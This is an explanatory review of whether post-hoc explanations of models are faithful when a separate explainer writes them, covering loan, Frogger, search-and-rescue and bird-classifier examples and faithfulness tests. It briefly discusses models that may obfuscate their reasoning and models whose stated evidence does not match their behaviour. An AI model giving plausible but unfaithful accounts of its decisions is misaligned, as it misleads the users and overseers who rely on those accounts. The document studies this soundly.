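# Are explanations of a model faithful when another model or a person writes them?

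## What faithfulness means and what changes when someone else explains

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after the fact, of why a machine-learning model gave some output. It can be a marked-up image, a list of weights or a few sentences of ordinary language. Sometimes the model that made the prediction also writes the explanation, but often a second model or a person writes it.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, described training one model to make predictions and a separate one, such as a neural network that generates text, to explain them. In his example, from Krening and colleagues, one model picks the moves in a game and another turns that model's internal state into remarks about strategy. The second model learned by imitating human players' remarks. Lipton wrote that such explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible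 they appear".

Suppose a bank uses a model that accepts or declines loan applications based on postcode. The application form also asks for income, but a different income never changes the decision. The bank trains a second model on its loan officers' past notes to read each form and decision and add a sentence of explanation. The first model refuses a woman from a poor district, and the second writes, "Your income is too low for this loan." She has no reason to doubt this, because her income is modest and loan officers often give that reason. But the sentence is false as an account of the first model, which would have refused her at any income.

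### Plausible and faithful

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) calls the model that people want to understand the target model, and calls what explains it the explainer. Here the loan model is the target model and the sentence-writer is the explainer, though a person can also be the explainer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the target model reached its output. The income sentence is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Camburu points out that printing the whole chain of functions a neural network applied to its input would explain the prediction completely but be of no use to a human reader.

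Other virtues, such as correctness, are easy to mistake for faithfulness. An explanation is correct in Camburu's sense if it gives a good argument for the task, whatever the model did. The sentence meets this standard because low income is a sound reason to refuse a loan. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) separates the two virtues by treating an explanation as a model of a model. The loan model is a model of borrowers, and the explanation is a model of the loan model, so the explanation can be right about borrowers but wrong about the loan model.

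Usefulness is also separate from faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls it utility, meaning that the explanation helps people do what they set out to do. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users come to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights explain how the system reached its answer.

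The difference matters most to people who act on an explanation. The applicant may spend two years finding a better-paid job and then receive a second refusal, and an inspector looking for discrimination by district will read a thousand refusals without finding any. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who takes a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Careful reading does not help much. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) observes that end users may have no way to tell a rationalisation from an account of the actual decision process.

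No explanation short enough to read is faithful in every detail. It approximates the computation and so loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it must differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They object that researchers kept finding such inputs and declaring the whole method unfaithful, even though every method would eventually fail that test. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful in one region of inputs but not in another. Suppose the loan model also refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, wherever they live. "It went by the postcode" is then wrong about a few applicants but right about the rest, so it is still worth keeping. The income sentence is unfaithful even by this standard, because income has no effect on any decision. Jacovi and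 Goldberg challenged the field to work out how faithful an explanation needs to be.

### An explainer with its own training

A second explainer also raises a separate problem, because its training need not connect its words to the target model's computation. Ordinary training of the target model doesn't supply that connection either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the root problem with post-hoc methods, since training a model only for prediction creates no explanatory interface whose variables are linked to the prediction. The connection therefore has to come from how the explainer learns, and the bank's explainer learned from loan officers' notes. Suppose the bank replaced its model with one that uses the local crime rate and reaches the same decisions. The explainer would still write about income, because its inputs and what its training rewarded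 would stay the same.

Jacovi and Goldberg single out this arrangement, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, as one where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) explain that the people who write the training explanations have no insight into how the model operates. The officers' notes, for example, record why officers refuse loans, not how the model decides. Madsen and colleagues were writing about models that explain themselves, which at least use the same weights for the prediction and the explanation, whereas an outside explainer usually doesn't share the model's weights.

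Privileged access is any advantage a model may have over every outside explainer when it explains itself. A model with privileged access may not use it. A language model explains an answer in a further run through the network, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing ensures this run accesses the representation behind the answer.

There are still decent reasons to use outside explainers. Camburu notes that a post-hoc explainer leaves the trained model unchanged, so its accuracy doesn't drop, whereas building an explanation module into a model and training the two together can make the predictions worse or better. Lipton adds that an explanation can inform people without exposing the mechanism. A diagnosis model that points a doctor to similar past cases gives her useful information, whatever happened inside the model. Similarly, a loan officer who reviews the refusal might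 find it useful to see five similar applicants and how they repaid. Lipton thinks human explanations are also of this kind, since people may decide by one process and explain by another.

Neither point makes the explanations more faithful, but the explainer's independence might. A network that explains itself may carry into its explanations the same biases that made people want an explanation, and Camburu suggests that external methods may be less prone to this. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, leave open how faithful models' own explanations remain when a model may try to obfuscate its reasoning. A separate explainer may not have learned the same incentive to do so. But someone trains the explainer too, and may have incentives of their own. A bank, for example, would much rather see explanations that cite income than ones that cite postcodes. Lipton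 warned against tuning explanations to placate people, and compared the result with college admissions, where talk of "leadership" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

### Three questions for any explainer

Some explainers get only the target model's inputs and outputs, while others also get its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Camburu warns that an explainer with only inputs and outputs can pick up correlations that do not reflect the model's inner workings. For example, postcode and income go together in most cities, so an explainer could say a model relied on income when it relied on postcode. Activations may hold the missing evidence, but an explainer can receive them and still write what people usually write. Lipton's warning was about Krening's explainer, which did receive the agent's internal state.

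An explainer model's training may reward resemblance to human text, as in the bank example, or a match with the target model's outputs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tie the reward more closely to the target model. Some of their explainers learn to predict what happens to the target's output when researchers remove part of the input or overwrite part of the activations. Under that kind of training, the bank explainer's answer of "income" would count as an error.

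It matters what an explainer's developers tested it on, because a test that repeats the training reward mostly shows that the training worked. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) judge methods by whether the check on an explanation stays independent of the explanation, which is a good criterion to apply in every case.

### What a passed test shows

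The easiest test compares the explanation with explanations people write, or asks people to rate it. The income sentence would score very well. Jacovi and Goldberg reject both versions as tests of faithfulness. People who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human reference answers describe what the model should do, so they don't help when the model is wrong. A high score shows that the text is plausible, but it can't identify a confabulation, a fluent and specific claim that nothing in the target model or its input supports, because a good confabulation reads just like the reference text.

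If the explanation is itself a small model or a rule, one can run it and count how often its outputs match the target model's. This is called fidelity, and it is the usual score for simple models that imitate complicated ones. If the income sentence is turned into the rule "refuse below 30,000 a year", the rule might agree with the bank's model on 90 applications in 100, since poor districts have low incomes. It then predicts refusals in that city fairly well. But concluding that the model uses income requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption underneath much of this work. If the test set had no well-paid people from poor districts or badly paid people from rich ones, agreement could reach 100 in 100 even though the rule is about the wrong input. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that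 when two mechanisms give the same outputs throughout a test, the test rates them as equally faithful.

Most explanations in words can't be run as programs, so researchers give them to an observer, either a person or another model. Simulatability is how well the observer predicts the target model's outputs using the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the observer predicts first without the explanation and then with it, and the difference measures how much the explanation helped. But an explanation can help for the wrong reason. "Your income is too low" reveals that the answer was no, so an observer predicting that same answer needs nothing else, a problem called label leakage. The explanation would also help predict decisions about new applicants even if the model used postcode instead of income, because the two are correlated. Mayne and colleagues raise the broader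 concern that any plausible explanation might help a predictor simply by supplying context, whoever wrote it. They also caution that an average gain may give too little assurance where the worst case matters. A gain in simulatability is decent evidence that an explanation is useful, which is how *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it.

The income sentence leads to a wrong prediction when someone changes the form. A counterfactual input is a changed version of an input, such as a form for the same woman with twice the income. The sentence suggests that the model will now accept her, but it still refuses. If someone restores her old income and changes her postcode to a richer one, the model accepts her because of a factor the explanation never mentioned. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) bases its definition of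 faithfulness on whether the inserted factor changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it, though a single example gives only a noisy signal.

The result of a faithfulness test depends heavily on which changes the tester makes to the input. Mayne and colleagues object to random word insertions, which often produce irrelevant or unnatural inputs, and to varying one thing at a time, which misses factors that work only in combination. When an observer has to predict the output on the changed input, as in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the explanation may also not imply an answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes annotators who disagreed about whether they could infer the model's answer about turtles and sharks from an explanation that compared lifespans. The paper therefore scores only the cases where the explanation entails an answer, so a vague explanation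 is tested on few cases.

An explanation that passes such tests identifies inputs that affect the output, but the tests don't show how those inputs affect it. The bank's model might work out both the typical income and the typical default rate from a postcode, and base its decision on only one of them. If the two rise and fall together across postcodes, no change to the form will reveal which one the model used. *What Would Falsify It?* similarly concludes that when a model explains itself and leaves out a cause, no number of transcripts can show whether the computation that produced the explanation used that cause, and that one has to examine the computation itself to find out.

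That takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the target model's internal values to see what they cause. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of the model suggested that a feature for Texas (a direction in the activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning) became active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part, the swap should not have had that effect. At the bank, an engineer could overwrite the value for typical income, leave the default rate alone, and see whether the refusal stands.

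This is stronger evidence than behaviour alone can give, but each prompt takes a great deal of human work. The Texas feature also belonged to a replacement model that the researchers had trained to imitate the original, although they measured the effect on the original's own answer. Šekrst and Geld emphasise the hardest difficulty, which is that an effect shows that some internal state matters but doesn't settle what to call it. If the bank's refusal turns into an acceptance, the engineer knows that the value she changed feeds the decision. She still doesn't know whether it stands for typical income or for the share of homeowners in the district, because either would have changed the decision in the same way.

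## A Frogger agent explained in the words of human players

The system Lipton described in his game-playing example isn't in the paper he cited, *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017). In that paper, five people taught an agent by explaining how to play the video game Mario Bros., and the agent tried their advice before relying on its own experience. The agent never explained anything itself. Lipton's description fits a system that two of Krening's co-authors, Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl, published soon afterwards with other colleagues, so his warning applies best to that system.

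The Mario study is still useful here because it shows what people leave out when they explain a game. None of the five gave a distance or a speed, although the agent's choices depended on where objects stood relative to Mario. Falling into chasms was the leading cause of death, but nobody gave advice about chasms when first asked to explain in their own words. An explainer trained on remarks like these will probably leave out the same things.

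### From players' remarks to generated sentences

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built an explainer for an agent that plays Frogger. In this arcade game, a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. They call their method AI rationalisation: explaining what an agent did as if a human had done it.

The researchers first recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing Frogger. A service transcribed the recordings, and the players matched their own remarks to their moves, giving 225 pairs of an action and a reason. Because unscripted remarks are hard to mark as right or wrong, the researchers used the pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences like the players' own based on the state of the game.

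The rules depend on the board before the move (s₁), the move (a) and the board after it (s₂). Each board consists of the frog's coordinates and the layout of the grid. The researchers ran the grammar on every possible triple (s₁, a, s₂) and set aside a fifth of the results for testing. They used the rest to train an encoder-decoder network to turn a triple into a sentence. Such networks convert one sequence into another and are common in machine translation. Ehsan and colleagues call the network's input the agent's internal state, but a spectator could see all of it on the screen.

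To score a sentence, the researchers found the most similar sentence the grammar could generate. They counted a match if the same rule produced both that sentence and the test sentence. The network's accuracy was 0.777 on a map with 25% obstacles, 0.687 on one with 50% and 0.80 on one with 75%. Always using the most common rule scored between 0.168 and 0.204, and choosing sentences at random scored 0.00. The researchers discarded any sentence that didn't resemble the grammar's output closely enough, which inflates the network's accuracy if those sentences were left out of the count instead of counted as errors.

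The network learned which remark suits which situation. But the test measures agreement with rules that the researchers wrote from players' remarks, not with the agent's reasons. The test cases came from all possible triples, so the researchers could have run the whole test without an agent that had learned to play.

### Two agents, one sentence

An agent that learns by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and error with rewards, chooses its moves in a way that has little to do with remarks. A common method, Q-learning, stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward to come, with later rewards counting for less, and apart from occasional experiments the agent takes the action with the highest number. After each move it updates the estimate:

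Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ shrinks future rewards, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Each update uses the reward to adjust a single number, without recording what the reward was for. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) points out that agents discard the qualitative features of their training, which makes it hard to recover a "why" that users can understand.

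The Frogger explainer doesn't receive even these numbers. Suppose two agents, A and B, each control a frog with one car approaching from the left and another directly ahead. Both learned to reach the top of the board without being hit. Because of a training error, B also earns a bonus for landing on the square to the frog's right, though nothing on the board marks that square. The table gives invented Q-values for both agents, with and without the cars.

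| Agent and board | Left | Up | Stay | Down | Right | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cars present | −80 | −80 | −70 | 54 | 57 | Right |
| A, cars removed | 57 | 60 | 57 | 54 | 57 | Up |
| B, cars present | −80 | −80 | −70 | 88 | 97 | Right |
| B, cars removed | 88 | 88 | 92 | 88 | 97 | Right |

When the cars are present, both agents move right. The explainer receives the same move and the same boards before and after it, so it writes the same sentence for both agents, perhaps "There were cars on my left and in front of me, so I moved right to avoid them." That is a fair account of A, which would have gone up if the road had been clear, but it is unfaithful to B, which goes right whether or not there are cars. An engineer trying to find out why B keeps drifting right would read, wrongly, that it was avoiding cars.

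Adding the Q-values to the explainer's input wouldn't fix this, because the network can't learn to use them from human players' remarks. Ehsan and colleagues picked Frogger partly because reinforcement learning does not learn to play it the way people do, so they were giving human reasons for the actions of an agent they expected to play differently.

### Rapport, speed and the robot's mind

Ehsan and colleagues don't claim that their sentences are faithful. They use "explanation" to imply an accurate account of the decision process, and "rationalisation" for an account that may be inaccurate but gives some insight into what the agent is doing. Like Lipton, they note that people's stated reasons may not be their real ones, and they add that others still accept these reasons as some insight into the speaker's mind. They expect rationalisations to be easy for non-experts to follow, to build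 rapport and confidence, and to be quick enough for people working alongside an agent in real time. They say other methods may have to supplement a rationalisation when someone needs a more accurate account.

This is a decent case for a robot companion that narrates what it is doing, but the comparison with people is weaker than it looks. A player who explains her own jump also made it, even if her explanation isn't quite right, whereas the Frogger sentences come from players who didn't make the agent's decision. The paper also opens with a more demanding use, in which the operator of a search-and-rescue robot wants to know why it failed so that she can retrain it or report a bug. Agent B has a bug of this sort, and a rationalisation would hide it from her.

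The researchers asked 53 adults to imagine that they were confined to a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch food packages. The participants watched three robots succeed and fail at this task on a redrawn Frogger board. The robots behaved identically and differed only in how they expressed themselves. One displayed the network's sentences, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one showed numerical utility values. Participants most often ranked the robot with the network's sentences first for satisfaction and the robot with the numbers last. All three pairwise differences were statistically significant. If the numbers were the agent's own estimates, the only output that came from the decision process was the one people liked least, although bare numbers wouldn't have told them much.

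One participant said that the sentences let them "get into" the robot's mind, and another said that the robot showed "what it's doing and why". Ehsan and colleagues report these comments as a success, and the sentences did build rapport. But these participants took a rationalisation for the robot's actual reasons, which its designers had not promised to give. The sentences came from a model of players' remarks, so they were closer to a typical Frogger player's thinking than to the robot's.

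### The 2019 follow-up

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the grammar and trained on people's own explanations. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and a microphone switched on for the player to explain the move. Players could correct the transcript. Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 samples. The researchers changed the name from "rationalisation" to "rationale generation", partly because "rationalisation" can suggest making excuses.

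They trained two versions of the explainer. The focused-view version saw a window of 7 by 7 squares around the frog, about as much as a Q-learning agent needed to play well. The complete-view version saw the whole board. In a first study, 128 people watched videos of five moves and rated three rationales for each: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and one the researchers had chosen as the best human remark. People rated the network's rationales higher than the random ones on every scale, including whether the rationale "helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did". They rated the best human remarks higher still. But the moves in the videos came from human players rather than a trained agent, so the study couldn't test whether the rationales matched an agent's reasons.

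In a second study, 65 people compared the two versions directly. Of these, 48 said the complete-view rationales gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the focused-view ones. The results were similar when they imagined a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). Participants thought the agent with complete-view rationales planned ahead, while the other was thinking "in the spur of the moment" and prone to mistakes. But both sets of rationales accompanied the same moves. Participants had correctly noticed a difference in how much of the board each explainer saw, and attributed it to the agent.

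This preference could mislead someone repairing a real agent. An agent that sees only the 7 by 7 window can't react to a log on the far side of the board, but the complete-view explainer can still cite that log as the agent's reason. One participant preferred the complete-view rationales after a failure because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning", but that reasoning might not exist in an agent that sees only the window.

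### Language models that explain a policy

Later work replaced the players' remarks with evidence about how the agent behaves. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked a large language model to explain agents from their observed states and actions alone. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) extended the method to more games and more language models.

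The method first fits a decision tree to the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the target model. Its training data include states that the agent reaches and states that the tree itself reaches, so that the tree can learn to recover from its own mistakes. To explain a move, a program follows the tree from its root to the chosen action and lists the tests along the way, such as whether a room is unexplored or contains rubble. The language model then turns this list into a short explanation, using a description of the environment and a few worked examples.

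The tree adds information from the agent's behaviour in many other states. Agents A and B choose the same move when the cars are there but different moves when the road is clear. If the training data include clear roads, a tree fitted to A would have to check for cars before moving right, whereas a tree fitted to B would not. That difference would support different explanations of the two agents from the language model. But two agents that behave identically in every observed state would still get the same kind of tree, even if their internal workings differed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree does not explicitly model causes, so the language model can only infer a possible intent from it.

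The researchers scripted the agents so that they would know the agents' intentions and could judge whether an explanation was correct. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, an engineer clears rubble from a grid of 20 rooms and a medic treats the victims. Under the script that the 2025 paper calls Search, both explore every room before doing anything else. Under the Rescue script, they clear rubble and help victims as soon as they find them. A human expert then checked whether each explanation identified the right script. Some of the test states were ambiguous because both scripts led to the same current move but different next ones, so these states tested the problem of agents A and B.

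For ambiguous states under Search, GPT-4's explanations identified the script in 90% of cases when it had the path through the tree, and in none when it had only sample states and actions from the agent or only the current observation. Without the tree, GPT-4 assumed that the agents were rescuing people, presumably because that is the sensible thing to do in a rescue task. Like the Frogger explainer, it wrongly gave the reason that a person would expect. Under Rescue, the assumption was right, and the two versions without the tree identified the script in 60% and 70% of cases.

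Each of these percentages is based on only 20 explanations, and the 2025 paper repeats the 2023 figures with the scripts renamed, so it isn't a replication. The explanations were much more accurate about the script than about the agent's specific target. In the ambiguous Search states, the version with the tree gave the right target in only 35% of cases. When a Search agent was one step from its target, that version scored 70%, against 95% for the version with sample states and actions. Scripted agents are probably an easy case, since a tree of if-then tests can imitate a short set of priorities much more easily than it can imitate a large neural network. Zhang and colleagues concede that the explanations aren't guaranteed to be faithful, but they think an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, like the rough ideas people form about the minds of other people or pets.

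In a test of usefulness, 29 people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with a tree-based explanation as with none, and about 14 times as high as with an explanation from sample states and actions. These ratios suggest that the explanations without the tree made predictions worse than having no explanation. Yet when participants compared the two kinds side by side, they showed no significant preference for the tree-based ones. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but rated it as highly as the other or higher, because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. A satisfaction ranking like the one in the first Frogger study would therefore probably not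 reveal that a robot's stated reasons were wrong.

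## Sentences that justify an image classifier's bird labels

The Frogger explainer worked from the board and the move, so it had no evidence of how the agent chose. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) gave a sentence generator more evidence of how an image classifier labelled bird photographs: some of the classifier's activations and the species it predicted. For a photograph labelled "western grebe", the generator might write that "this bird has a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye".

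Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations from justifications. An introspective explanation describes how the model reached its output. It might name a filter in the network that had a high activation, which helps only if someone has worked out what the filter responds to. A justification describes how the visible evidence fits the label. They chose justifications because they thought these might be more useful to people who don't know how vision systems work. Like Ehsan and colleagues, they didn't promise an account of the computation. But each explanation begins with words like "This is a western grebe because", and a reader could easily think it explains how the classifier chose the label.

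### Descriptions with a "because" in front

The generator learned from 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five human-written sentences for each photograph. The writers described the birds, but nobody asked them to explain why a bird belonged to its species or why a classifier would assign that label. The system prints the label and the word "because", and the generator writes the rest of the sentence.

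The generator receives 8,192 activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer and a vector that stands for the species. Two stacked LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one step at a time, then produce the sentence word by word. The first part of the training objective, the relevance loss, falls as the generator gets better at predicting the next word of the human sentence:

L = −(1/N) Σ Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀…wₜ, I, C)

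Here I is the image, C is the species and w₀…wₜ are the words so far. The sums run over the words in each sentence and the N examples in a batch. (The paper omits the minus sign that the formula needs if training is to minimise it.) A generator can do well on this loss with sentences that would fit many species, such as "This is a white bird with grey wings."

The second part, the discriminative loss, pushes the generator towards sentences that identify the species. Hendricks and colleagues trained a separate sentence classifier to guess the species from a human sentence alone. It was right for 22% of unseen sentences. They then froze it and used it to score the generator's output. The reward R(w̃) for a generated sentence w̃ is the probability that the sentence classifier gives to the bird's true species. Training minimises

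L − λ E[R(w̃)]

where λ sets how much the reward counts and E is the average over sentences the generator might write.

Ordinary training can't use this reward directly. It works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, but the generator has to pick actual words before the sentence classifier can score them. A small change in a weight makes "red" slightly more probable, yet the sampled word either is "red" or isn't, so there is no slope to follow back through the choice. Averaging over every possible sentence would avoid the problem, but there are far too many. Hendricks and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method based on the identity

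∇E[R(w̃)] = E[R(w̃) ∇ log p(w̃)]

The generator can compute the gradient on the right. It samples a sentence, receives the reward, and shifts its weights to make that sentence more probable in proportion to the reward. This also suits a reward given for a whole sentence. For example, an all-black bird with a bright red eye is a bronzed cowbird, but neither "black" nor "red eye" identifies the species alone.

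The reward is higher for sentences that reveal the species, which makes label leakage likely. It also depends on the true species rather than the image classifier's prediction.

### What the scores measure

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full generator with four reduced versions. The image score and the species score both use CIDEr, which counts word sequences shared with human sentences and gives more weight to rare ones. The image score compares a generated sentence with the human sentences about the same photograph, and the species score compares it with all the human sentences about that species. For the species rank, they compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species and recorded where the true species placed. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five versions' sentences for 91 photographs by how well the sentences explained the label.

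| Generator | Image score | Species score | Species rank (1 is best) | Bird watchers' mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Image only | 42.0 | 35.3 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Image and label, no reward | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image and reward, no label | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Full version | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full version came first on every measure. The five versions ranked in the same order on METEOR, another measure of overlap with the human sentences, as on the image score. The bird watchers' preferences were slight, since their average ranks for the versions were close to 3, the average that random ranking would give.

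The label-only generator never sees the photograph and writes the same sentence for every bird of a species, yet the bird watchers ranked it second. It even beat the image-only generator on the image score. A sentence can therefore do fairly well on these measures without any information about how the classifier handled a particular photograph.

None of the measures tests whether the classifier used the attribute that the sentence names. Someone could compute all of them without rerunning the classifier, but testing this would require running it on counterfactual inputs, such as the same bird with a different beak.

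### A grebe on open water

Suppose a classifier's second-to-last layer includes one number for open water and another for a pointy yellow beak, each either 0 or 1. Its score for "western grebe" is 5 × water − 2, and it gives that label when the score is above zero. For a photograph of a grebe on a lake, the score is 3. Editing the photograph to put the bird on grass lowers the score to −2 and changes the label. Giving the bird a short black beak instead leaves the score at 3.

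The generator produces the sentence "This is a western grebe because this bird has a pointy yellow beak." The bird does have that beak, and the beak helps people recognise the species. But the classifier did not use the beak, so the sentence gives a false reason for the classifier's label.

A second classifier has the same activations but scores a grebe as 5 × beak − 2. It gives the original photograph the same score, 3, and the same label. As with the two Frogger agents, the explainer gets the same input in both cases and writes the same sentence. The classifiers differ in their last-layer weights, which the explainer never receives. The sentence is faithful to the second classifier but not to the first.

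The first classifier's activations can contain information about the beak because the same layer serves 200 species, and some of the other labels may depend on beaks. The generator learns to use whatever information in those activations helps it predict human words, whether or not the last layer uses it for this label. Even if the activations contained nothing about beaks, the generator could infer the beak from the label, as the label-only version does. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the generator the label "painted bunting" for photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole, its sentences mentioned colours that weren't there.

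### Checking each phrase against the picture

In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to stop the generator from mentioning attributes, such as these false colours, that are typical of a species but missing from the photograph. They sampled 100 candidate sentences for each image and split each one into phrases such as "red beak". A grounding model, trained on other images to match phrases to regions, found the box in the photograph that best matched each phrase. A new network, the phrase-critic, then used the phrases, regions and matching scores to score the whole sentence. The system discarded sentences to which the generator had assigned too low a probability and picked the one with the highest critic score from the rest.

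The critic learned from pairs of sentences, one accurate and one with altered attributes, such as "black head" in place of "red head". Its training loss pushed it to score the accurate sentence at least one point higher.

Crowd workers then checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 photographs. The share of sentences in which every phrase was correct rose from 52.10% to 61.97%, although both figures are slightly lower in the paper's body text. The share of correct phrases rose only from 76.64% to 77.96%. The descriptions of the birds did improve, but nearly four in ten sentences still contained an error.

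The repair doesn't help with the grebe, because the critic only checks the sentence against the photograph. It detects the pointy yellow beak and accepts the sentence whichever classifier produced the label. Hendricks and colleagues say they aim for rationalisations rather than introspective explanations, so this isn't a failure by their standard. The "Visual Fidelity" score in *Believing without Seeing* (2025) has the same limit, because it measures how well an explanation reflects the image.

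Checking explanations against the picture can even remove a faithful one. In one of the 2018 paper's failure cases, a bird with a black beak held a red fruit, and the critic approved "red beak". If a classifier had made the same mistake and relied on it, "red beak" would have correctly described what the classifier relied on, despite being wrong about the image. A perfect critic would delete that explanation, even though someone debugging the classifier would want to read it.

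The boxes may add to the confusion, because a box around the beak shows where the grounding model found a beak, but a user might think the classifier relied on that area. Crowd workers found explanations with boxes more informative than those without in 41.9% of cases and equally informative in another 49.3%. The system also writes sentences explaining why a bird isn't some other species, for example because it lacks a long flat bill. To write them, it picks a phrase that is typical of the other species but fits the photograph badly. It doesn't change the bill and rerun the classifier, so these sentences are no better evidence of what the classifier uses.

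### Reading the classifier without human explanations

Later methods stopped using human-written sentences but still used the classifier's activations. Text-To-Concept, a 2023 method, translates these activations into the space of CLIP, a model that places images and matching texts close together. It then chooses the phrase closest to the translated activations. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, show that it explained the label "cat" with "cushions". The cushions were prominent in the photograph, and the method doesn't check what contributed to the label. Their alternative, TEXTER, finds the units that contributed most to the label, generates an image that strongly activates them, and picks phrases that match this image.

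Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, then tested such phrases against the classifier itself. For each phrase they computed a direction v in the classifier's activations that brings them closer to the phrase in CLIP's space. The phrase's score is

∇g(z) · v

where z is the activations and g(z) is the classifier's score for the predicted class. A positive result means that a small step in the phrase's direction makes the label more likely, and a negative result means that it makes the label less likely. For the water-based grebe classifier, a step towards "pointy beak" would score zero and a step towards "open water" would score 5.

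The test covered 1,000 images with each of five classifiers. Text-To-Concept's top phrase had a negative score in 35% to 49% of images, depending on the classifier, meaning that by this measure the phrase counted against the label. Phrases picked at random from the same list had negative scores in 62% to 86% of images, so Text-To-Concept's access to the classifier's activations did help. TEXTER's rate was 25% to 31% on four classifiers and 63% on the fifth.

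The paper's new method, FaithTrace, had a negative rate of only 1% to 4%, but it picks phrases by this same score, so the low rate mostly shows that the selection worked. The score also depends on how well the translation into CLIP's space captures a phrase's meaning. It measures what would make the label more likely, which may differ from what made it more likely in a given photograph. A language model that knew only the label wrote 100 of the 130 candidate phrases for each image, so a high-scoring phrase might describe something that isn't in the picture.

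Still, one of its examples resembles the grebe example. A classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron. Text-To-Concept's explanation was "bird in motion", TEXTER's was "foraging behavior", and FaithTrace's was "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background caused the error. That diagnosis is plausible and useful to someone fixing the classifier, but they didn't report replacing the background to see whether the label changed.

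### Vision-language models that explain their own answers

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. Some have a separate explanation module that, like the bird generator, receives both the task model's activations and its answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) removed the question and the answer from such a module's inputs, so that it had to rely on the activations, and measured whether the same parts of the input mattered to the answer and to the explanation. On one dataset this agreement rose for the text input but not for the image, and on a second dataset the expected rise didn't appear for either. Withholding the answer from the module seems to make its explanations more faithful only sometimes.

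Other vision-language models write the answer and the explanation with the same network, so they don't have an outside explainer's disadvantage. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in *EDCT-Bench* by editing the evidence each model cited. In one example, a model cited a racket's strings as the basis for its answer. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again. The test used 300 image-question pairs, and a model scored a point for an edit only if both its new answer and its new explanation fitted the edited image. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 0.60, and the other five scored between 0.44 and 0.57. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

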